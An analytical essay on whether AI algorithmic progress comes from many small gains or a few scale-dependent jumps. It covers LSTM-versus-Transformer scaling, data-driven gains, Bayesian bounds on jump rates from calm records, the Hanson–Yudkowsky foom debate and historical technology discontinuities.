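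When every gain is constant across scales, changing the baseline only moves the curve up or down on a logarithmic chart. When gains depend on scale, changing the baseline also changes the curve's shape. The same models and inventions can then produce a steady ramp with one baseline and a single step followed by a flat line with another.

This matters for estimates that use time as a proxy for better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example in which the Transformer is *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale, though nobody changes anything in between. Counting the wider gap as algorithmic progress would give a tenfold improvement over the seven years, or about 39 per cent a year.

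The main version of the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models holds the exponents for parameters and data fixed. If the real exponents became steeper when Transformers replaced LSTMs, the terms for the publication date would absorb the difference. The historical data alone can't rule this out, since versions with changing exponents fit about as well.

### Five orders of magnitude

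The 352-fold gain comes from experiments far smaller than the models it describes. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stay below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the result to recent models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Its reviewer calls this extrapolation heroic and adds that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much the total depends on the gap between the two exponents. Making the gap 25 per cent smaller or larger while keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP changes the total from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. If they instead keep the coefficient *A* fixed, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second calculation is too pessimistic, because it also changes the losses they measured directly. In both calculations, the two scale-dependent changes still account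 for most of the progress.

The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated. Because 22,000 lies inside the first of the two ranges, the shortfall alone is weak evidence that innovations are missing. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training text, for which they cite gains of up to 3-fold, and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), for which they give a gain of 1.68-fold. Including both in full would raise the total to about 17,000-fold, though overlap would probably reduce that.

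Revisions to the paper also seem to have cut its estimate of the total gain by more than half. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an earlier version projected a 21,400-fold gain by 2025. Two more years of growth at 63 per cent a year would raise the current figure for 2023 to only about 8,900-fold.

The modern and retro Transformers have slightly different scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as no difference in scaling, but it would imply that the gain from the post-2017 changes nearly doubles between 10¹⁶ FLOP and 2023 compute.

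Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer LSTM, after finding that two layers did worse, and acknowledge that more tuning could improve how it scales. They trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. This may favour the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict tokens early in a text as well as Transformers do but fall behind on later ones. However, Gundlach and colleagues passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time when training the LSTM, which could have hurt its performance.

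Other work suggests that new designs don't usually change the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) compared two recurrent designs, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, and found almost the same exponent for both, about 0.066 in the amount of training data. They didn't test a Transformer, so their result doesn't contradict the steeper slope.

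In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent relative of the LSTM that they had helped to develop. Across 672 training runs of between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, xLSTM consistently had the lower loss for the same compute. Switching from xLSTM to an ordinary Transformer therefore brings no gain in pre-training. Some of the 352-fold difference may reflect weaknesses of the early LSTM that researchers later found ways to fix.

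The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain does depend on scale, the chart of progress against an ordinary Transformer would rise instead of staying flat.

### Does the progress come from data?

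Better training text could also explain a smooth curve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, and measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

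At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, the text accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, but additive scores evidently don't guarantee that compute savings multiply.

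This result is easier to reconcile with the account by Gundlach and colleagues than it first appears to be. The experiment starts with the recipe for GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and gives every recipe its best split between parameters and text, so it excludes both of the large scale-dependent changes. The remaining model-side improvement is 1.24-fold a year, a modest rate similar to the one the ablations imply.

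The gain from better text may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can store little, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at low compute, but the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering is best. For such an improvement β is negative, so the gain gradually disappears as budgets grow.

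*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the training of GPT-2 with later reproductions by Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's version of the largest model matched the original's score on a text-completion test with fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of about 100 billion, and his small version needed fewer than 10 billion. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 repeatedly on the same text and probably used a poor split between parameters and tokens. Gundlach guesses that the same quantity of better text would give only a 2- to 4-fold gain, and that the rest came from using the text better.

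The shape of the curve also depends on the benchmark. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a diverse 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than a 2019 collection of ordinary web pages. They think the Pile probably has too little in common with the questions in their benchmarks. Their data curve fell in 2020, but a test of legal or programming knowledge might have shown a rise.

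Whether better data produces a smooth trend depends on how the gains arrive. Patel and Han measured a handful of datasets, too few to show how the sizes of the gains are distributed. They note that most of these datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, so further filtering has a limited supply of text to draw on.

### What would separate the two accounts?

If progress consists of many small gains that apply equally at every scale, small and large models improve at the same rate, but if it depends on a few changes that help more at larger scales, small models improve much more slowly. Using the earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers at the growing frontier of compute, but only about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from one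 change, the switch to the Transformer.

The speedrun's gains are similar on its small and medium tracks, which fits the many-gains account for changes within the Transformer era. The speedrun's rate of progress is also faster than the other account predicts. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's average rate since GPT-2 implies a 6.77-fold gain. He attributes some of the difference to tricks that work only on small models, but thinks his experiments probably also miss some innovations.

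Evidence from larger models is harder still to explain with two changes. Over four years, the halving times Ho and colleagues found would imply gains of roughly 280-fold for matching GPT-2 and 120-fold for matching the much larger Gopher, but only about 9-fold for Megatron-LM. These gains came after the Transformer, and the performance being matched stayed fixed, so growing compute can't inflate them. Better data, many unlisted improvements and scatter in the published results are all possible explanations.

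The switch to the Transformer should also have shown up in the historical curve. The fitted exponents imply that the Transformer and LSTM lines cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, far below the compute of notable models in 2017. Adoption would then have begun with a jump of about 77-fold, a log gain of 4.3, before the steady climb. The smooth equation that Ho and colleagues fitted could not have shown that jump. Slow adoption can spread such a jump over time, because laboratories use methods of different quality at any one time and the average improves only as they switch.

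A scale-dependent change produces no step if developers adopt it near the budget where it starts to help. The rebalancing of parameters and text comes close to this, since it made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP and became valuable only as budgets grew. Such a change appears as a bend on a logarithmic chart, and a series of them could keep a curve rising for decades without a visible jump. Forethought argues that larger budgets also make these methods easier to discover, because a bigger advantage is noticeable even in a poor implementation.

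A slowdown in compute growth would help distinguish the two explanations. If progress comes only from scale-dependent gains, the curve should flatten as soon as compute budgets stop growing, whereas a steady flow of small inventions should keep it rising at the same slope. Epoch AI observed in a 2026 review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely reason. But that year also brought large advances in post-training, which neither explanation covers.

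The most direct test is to train a plain LSTM at a much larger scale. The largest LSTMs in the experiments used somewhat less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. At a thousand times that compute, the LSTM's disadvantage against a Transformer of equal performance would be about seven times as large, according to the fitted exponents. One run at 10²⁰ FLOP would take about 0.03 per cent of the compute Beck and colleagues used for their study, although a fair test would need many tuning runs. If the disadvantage were no larger than at small scale, the total that Gundlach and colleagues can account for would fall from 3,360-fold to a few hundredfold.

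## What can a smooth record rule out?

Forecasters start with a curve that has risen steadily for some years and want to infer the distribution of gains behind it, because that distribution determines how likely a sudden jump is.

### Counting calm years

Suppose jumps arrive independently of one another at an unknown average rate of ν a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−ν*T*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a calm record leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent level:

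$$e^{-\nu T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nu = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The language-model data that Ho and colleagues collected span 11 years. If those years contained no jump, the upper bound on the rate is 0.27 jumps a year, or one every 3.7 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one jump in the next five years would be 1 − *e*^(−1.36), or 74 per cent. So 11 years without a jump don't rule out a better-than-even chance of one in the next five.

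They are also compatible with a rate of zero, which in fact fits them best. Getting a single probability out of this range requires a prior, meaning a set of weights on the possible rates before anyone looks at the record. With equal weight on every rate, the chance that the next *h* years are calm as well is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\nu (T+h)}\,d\nu}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\nu T}\,d\nu} = \frac{T}{T+h}$$

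The chance of a jump in the next *h* years after *T* calm years is therefore *h*/(*T* + *h*). After 11 calm years, the chance of a jump in the next five is 5/16, or 31 per cent.

A uniform prior is hard to defend, though, because it makes a rate between 100 and 101 jumps a year as likely as a rate between 0 and 1. An exponential prior gives more weight to low rates and is as easy to use, because a prior with an average of one jump in *b* years has the same effect as adding *b* calm years to the record.

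| Prior on the yearly rate of jumps | Chance of a jump in five years, after 11 calm years |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 31% |
| Weight proportional to 1/√ν | 17% |
| Exponential, averaging one jump in 23 years | 13% |
| Exponential, averaging one jump in 1,000 years | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same record, which lowers the chance from 18 per cent to 13 in the third row and barely changes it in the last. The forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand about technologies of this kind.

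### One calm decade, two fields

For a more specific comparison, take the two versions of the running example, both with 20 innovations a year and an average log gain of 0.05. Suppose ten years pass without a single log gain above 0.5, a 1.65-fold improvement. This is a low threshold for a jump, only half a normal year's progress, so the record is more likely to distinguish the two fields.

If sizes are exponential, the chance that one gain exceeds 0.5 is *e*^(−0.5/0.05), or 0.000045. The expected number of such gains in a decade of 200 gains is 0.009, so the chance of a decade with none is *e*^(−0.009), or 99 per cent. If sizes are Pareto with α = 1.5, the chance that one gain exceeds 0.5 is (0.0167/0.5)^1.5, or 0.0061. The expected number in a decade is then 1.2, and the chance of none is *e*^(−1.2), or 30 per cent.

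The calm decade favours the thin tail by 99 to 30, or 3.3 to 1. Somebody who started with even odds should now give the heavy tail a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.99), or 23 per cent. The chance of a gain above 0.5 in the next five years is 46 per cent in the heavy-tailed field and 0.5 per cent in the thin-tailed one, so the overall chance is

$$0.23 \times 0.46 + 0.77 \times 0.005 \approx 0.11$$

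Before the record it was 23 per cent. Ten years of perfect calm have cut the risk roughly in half.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column always uses the same size of gain as the record.

| Assumption | Calm record, thin tail | Calm record, heavy tail | Odds for the thin tail | Chance of a large gain in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 11% |
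| Record of 30 years | 97% | 2.6% | 37 | 1.6% |
| Only gains above 1.0 count | 100% | 65% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Heavy tail has α = 2 | 99% | 61% | 1.6 | 9% |
| Heavy tail has α = 3 | 99% | 94% | 1.1 | 1.7% |
| Prior odds of 9 to 1 for the thin tail | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 1.9% |
| Prior odds of 9 to 1 for the heavy tail | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 33% |

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 25 calm years if gains above 0.5 count as large, and 70 if only gains above 1.0 do. A milder tail makes large gains rarer, but the calm record is also weaker evidence against it. These effects partly cancel, so α = 2 gives nearly the same forecast as α = 1.5.

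In principle, an analyst with a list of individual gains could do better than one with only the curve. The Pareto field has no gains below 0.0167, whereas 28 per cent of exponential gains are smaller than that, so a list of 200 gains would easily distinguish the two. But this test relies on the small gains, which may not be informative about the large ones. In the field described earlier, 99 innovations in 100 are partial improvements and one in 100 replaces the whole method. That field has a calm decade about 21 per cent of the time, and the list of gains in such a decade looks almost perfectly exponential.

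### Why a single gain counts for more than a calm decade

A large gain is much stronger evidence about the tail than the absence of one. In the running example, the probability of a log gain above 1.0 in a given decade is 35 per cent if sizes follow the Pareto distribution and 0.00004 per cent if they are exponential. Seeing such a gain therefore favours the heavy tail by about 850,000 to 1, while a decade without one favours the thin tail by 1.5 to 1.

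Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, treats this asymmetry as a general principle. A heavy-tailed process can easily produce a long run of ordinary values and so look thin-tailed, but a thin-tailed process almost never produces an extreme value. Observers can therefore reject a thin tail, but they cannot fully accept one unless they understand the process. His example is the Argentine stock market, which fell far enough on 12 August 2019 to change the estimated tail in a single day. He argues that an estimate can move towards heavier tails overnight but takes a very long time to move back.

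His worked example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. The chance of that is about 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under a power law of the same scale with an index of 2. Someone who was 99.9999 per cent sure of the normal distribution before the loss should afterwards give it a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁵.

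The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to innovations only if the gain is real and comes from a single innovation. The 12-fold first step in the second speedrun track would decisively rule out a thin tail if it were one innovation, but it combined many. A very large gain also rules out only the particular thin-tailed distribution being tested. The field with occasional whole-method replacements would produce tenfold gains without a power law, though Taleb quotes the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's complaint that anyone can add jumps to a model after the event.

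A calm record has a further effect when the tail is heavy: it understates the long-run pace. In the Pareto field, gains above 0.5 supply on average

$$20 \times 3 \times 0.0167^{1.5} \times 0.5^{-0.5} \approx 0.18$$

of the yearly log gain of 1.0. A decade without any of them therefore has an expected slope of about 0.82, and the true long-run pace is a fifth higher than the chart suggests. Taleb calls the true average the "shadow mean", because part of it lies in events that have not yet happened. Estimating it from the record alone takes a lot of data. By his figures, it takes 737 draws from a one-sided stable law with α = 1.5 to steady the average as much as 30 normal draws would, and 1.9 million draws if α is 1.25. At 20 innovations a year, that is 37 years and 94,000 years.

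The tail also affects how to interpret an unexpectedly good decade. According to *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions* (2012), a surprising average means that the whole distribution has shifted if tails are thin, but most likely comes from one exceptional draw if they are heavy. If efficiency rises twice as fast as usual, an analyst should expect the faster pace to continue under thin tails, but look for one responsible invention under heavy tails.

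### Jumps that the data cannot show

All these calculations depend on every jump being visible. If only a fraction *q* of jumps is visible, visible jumps arrive at a rate of *q*ν, and the bound on ν rises to 3/(*qT*). With *q* at one half, the bound after 11 calm years is 0.54 jumps a year instead of 0.27.

How visible a jump is depends on the spacing and accuracy of the observations. In the thin-tailed running example, ordinary progress over a gap of Δ years varies with a standard deviation of √(0.1Δ). If each observation also misses the true log efficiency by a random error with standard deviation *s*, a jump of size *g* stands out from the normal variation by

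$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{0.1\,\Delta + 2s^2}}$$

standard deviations. The table shows this for a log gain of 1.0.

| Gap between observations | Exact measurements | Error of 0.5 in each |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 11 | 1.4 |
| One year | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Three years | 1.8 | 1.1 |

An error of 0.5 means that a typical measurement is off by a factor of 1.65, which is plausible when the data come from different laboratories. With errors that large, more frequent observations barely help, and a jump that multiplies efficiency by 2.7 is hidden by the scatter. Averaging many models on each side of the jump would reveal it, but the trend moves in the time it takes for that many models to appear.

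For language models, *q* is probably well below 1. The smooth curve that Ho and colleagues fitted would have hidden even the arrival of the Transformer, a possible jump of 4.3 in log terms, so the 11 years might have included large jumps.

Broad indices hide jumps in another way. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) built an index of AI performance from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. The index covers 8,858 task-dataset combinations, 1,106 of which have at least ten entries. For each day, they average the rates of improvement across all combinations with a new best result, giving more weight to those with more entries. They multiply this average by the number of combinations that improved, divide by the number that joined the index in the past year, and compound the result over time.

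Suppose 1,000 combinations joined the index in the past year and the best score on one task doubles on a day when nothing else improves. The index then rises by 0.1 per cent. For measures of error, where lower is better, the formula uses 1 minus the ratio of the new error to the old. A tenfold reduction counts as 0.90 and a hundredfold reduction as 0.99, so both raise the index by nearly the same amount.

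Douglas and Verstyuk annotate ten of the index's steps. Two came from a single combination, and each of the other eight came from between 3 and 43 combinations that improved on the same day. Simultaneous improvements suggest a shared cause, such as someone trying one method on many tasks, but the index alone can't show whether there was one.

They explain the trend with an economic model in which output grows with computing capacity to the power 0.2 and the number of researchers to the power 0.8. They took those exponents from payroll data rather than fitting them to the curve. The model has an R² of 0.73 for the index over 14 yearly observations, and between 0.66 and 0.79 for chess, image recognition and language modelling separately. Averaging thousands of tasks did not improve the fit, so independent noise in single tasks is probably not the main source of the misfit. Part of the misfit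 seems to come from a slow acceleration, which they attribute to a rising share of computing power going to AI. They warn that a few decades of yearly observations, each related to the one before, is a small sample.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

People who worry about AI risk have long argued about the size of jumps, because a large one could put a single project far ahead of all the others. The best-known debate took place in the late 2000s between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. They argued about whether an AI system could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world, which they called "foom".

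In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the debate. The program had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and it surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any professional. He wrote that this happened merely because DeepMind improved and simplified the design, without any system improving itself.

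Hanson replied that one AlphaGo Zero should not much change estimates of how big advances in AI research generally are, just as one unusually big earthquake should not much change estimates of how big earthquakes generally are. Two such gains in a row would be stronger evidence. In his reading of the literature on innovation, most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, although a few have been very large.

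In September 2019, Robin Hanson explained to the research group AI Impacts why the size of the steps matters so much to him. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagines that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it arrives in one lump, it has a half per cent chance of arriving each year, including next year. If it needs a great many small steps, it will arrive perhaps 10 per cent earlier or later than expected, and arrival next year is practically impossible. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but considered it in line with 70 years of computing.

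Whether AlphaGo Zero should change someone's estimate depends on what they believed before. Someone who already accepts a heavy tail and has seen three jumps in 70 years would estimate a rate of 0.043 a year. A fourth jump the next year raises the rate to 4/71, or 0.056, and a fifth the year after raises it to 0.069. Hanson's earthquake comparison describes this case. Someone who believed in a thin tail would have to abandon that belief after one jump, given odds like the 850,000 to 1 above. Yudkowsky took Hanson's position to be that the need for accumulated human knowledge prevents fast gains, and a single case can refute a claim like that. Hanson thought he had claimed only that big gains are rare.

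The size of the jump is also in some doubt. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that amateur Go programs were gaining about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016, perhaps eight years ahead of that forecast. Some of that lead came from DeepMind spending far more on Go than anyone had before, which an efficiency measure would not count.

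Yudkowsky complained that nothing seemed able to refute Hanson's position. Hanson quotes him asking "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending", and in answer proposed a test using citations. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most fields follow the same roughly lognormal curve. If progress in machine learning came in unusually big lumps, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and Hanson expected that they were not. He conceded that the test would fail if citations depended on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Patent data give another reason for caution, since Silverberg and Verspagen found much thinner tails for citations than for financial returns to the same kind of invention.

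### Does more research make jumps rarer?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the AlphaGo jump. He argues that big jumps are possible in a small field because nobody has yet looked in the obvious places. Once many people work on a problem, they find the easy gains quickly and progress becomes smooth. The first aeroplanes could surprise the world because few people were trying to build one and the early machines weren't very useful. By the time aircraft mattered, an industry was improving them step by step.

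One objection is that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Small start-ups sometimes overtake large companies in crowded markets with plenty of money at stake. Crowding may also be a result of smooth progress rather than its cause, because a field with many small, profitable improvements will attract many people.

The compound Poisson process shows which conditions the argument depends on. Suppose more researchers produce more innovations, but the sizes still come from the same Pareto distribution.

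| Innovations a year | Typical yearly log gain | Ten-year wobble | Log gain above 1.0 | Single gain above a normal year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 23% | once in 23 years | once in 23 years |
| 40 | 2 | 18% | once in 12 years | once in 33 years |
| 80 | 4 | 14% | once in 6 years | once in 46 years |

(The wobble is again half the width of the middle 80 per cent of totals.) More effort makes the curve smoother and single gains smaller relative to a year's progress. But a 2.7-fold gain from a single innovation is four times as common with 80 innovations a year as with 20, so some project is more likely to pull far ahead through one discovery.

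Christiano's prediction holds in absolute terms only if extra researchers split big gains into smaller ones. If the number of innovations doubles to 40 a year and each is half as large, the yearly total stays at 1.0 and gains above 1.0 come once in 33 years instead of once in 23. Splitting is plausible when many researchers publish partial results, and less plausible when the gain depends on a whole design working at once.

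### Counting jumps in history

A forecaster who needs a prior for the rate of jumps can look at other technologies. AI Impacts did this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers looked for technologies that might have improved abruptly, chose measures for which they could find data, and extrapolated the past trend at each point. They expressed each departure from the trend in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best result five years ago was 600 units, the trend was two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

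*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities worth ten years or more of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 were both large, meaning worth at least 100 years, and robust, meaning the past trend was clear enough that the new point obviously departed from it. Ten events caused those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, intercontinental missiles, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

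On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year. These discontinuities accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress, or 16 per cent on a log scale. If the same yearly rate applied to AI training, the chance of one in the next five years would be about 0.5 per cent (last row of the first table).

This number does not transfer well because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it describes its result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judging each one mostly from its article. He found 12 with a big discontinuity and guessed that about four would count as large and robust. The technologies with a discontinuity had it, on average, 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever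 came later. He estimated a discontinuity in about 10 per cent of technologies, with a chance of 1 per cent a year in those, or 0.1 per cent a year overall. The agreement with AI Impacts is weaker support than it looks, because the average wait leaves out technologies that never jumped and one person made all the judgements.

The definition is a bigger problem. It measures jumps in years of past progress, so a fast technology needs a much larger gain than a slow one to qualify. In a trend that improves by 1 per cent a year, a 2.7-fold gain is worth 100 years. At a log gain of 1.0 a year, the pace of language models in the 2024 estimate, ten years' progress is a 22,000-fold gain and 100 years' is about 10⁴³-fold. A tenfold gain from one invention would count as 2.3 years and would not appear in the list. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years from AlexNet, the 2012 program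 that transformed image recognition, or in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. These findings are little evidence against jumps of two or three years, which would matter a great deal in AI. The one large jump in Stockfish's efficiency came in 2020, after the chess data end.

The number of jumps counted also depends on the measure and on the fitted curve. Nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, whereas earlier explosives had taken a thousand years to go from about 0.5 to 2 times TNT's level. But it is not clear that nuclear weapons made explosions any cheaper. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but Grace notes that a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier warships better, reduces its lead to 11 or 13 years.

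Some of these jumps had causes that an observer could have watched. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged by 1909. It could not cross the Atlantic, so it did not affect the record for the crossing. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and when one had the range in 1919 it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped because a smooth trend in one technology crossed a threshold. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, since a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. In both cases an observer could have seen warning of the jump in the new technology's own trend, but not in the record.

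Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconducting temperatures, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not the lull that would follow if progress came from searching a fixed set of techniques. She lists the full distribution of step sizes, including small ones, among the project's open questions.

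### What smoothness excludes and what it leaves open

An 11-year record rules out the following, provided that the data are good enough to show a jump:

- Jumps that come much more often than once in four years on the same measure.
- A field that advances mainly by a few big steps of constant size across scales. With one exponential innovation a year averaging a log gain of 1.0, a decade without any gain above 0.5 happens about once in 430 decades.
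- A tail index well below 1 in the range of sizes that the field has already explored, because the largest gain would then dominate the chart.

The same record leaves these possibilities open:

- A jump once in 20 or 30 years, which means a chance of roughly 15 to 22 per cent in any five.
- Almost any tail beyond the largest gain so far, including whether it has a maximum.
- A large jump in one task or component that a broad index has averaged away.
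- A rival method that is improving quickly from a lower level and has not yet overtaken the method on the chart.
- A handful of innovations whose advantage grows with compute, in place of many small ones.
- A long-run pace about a fifth higher than the calm years suggest.
- More jumps in absolute terms if research effort grows, even while the line gets straighter.
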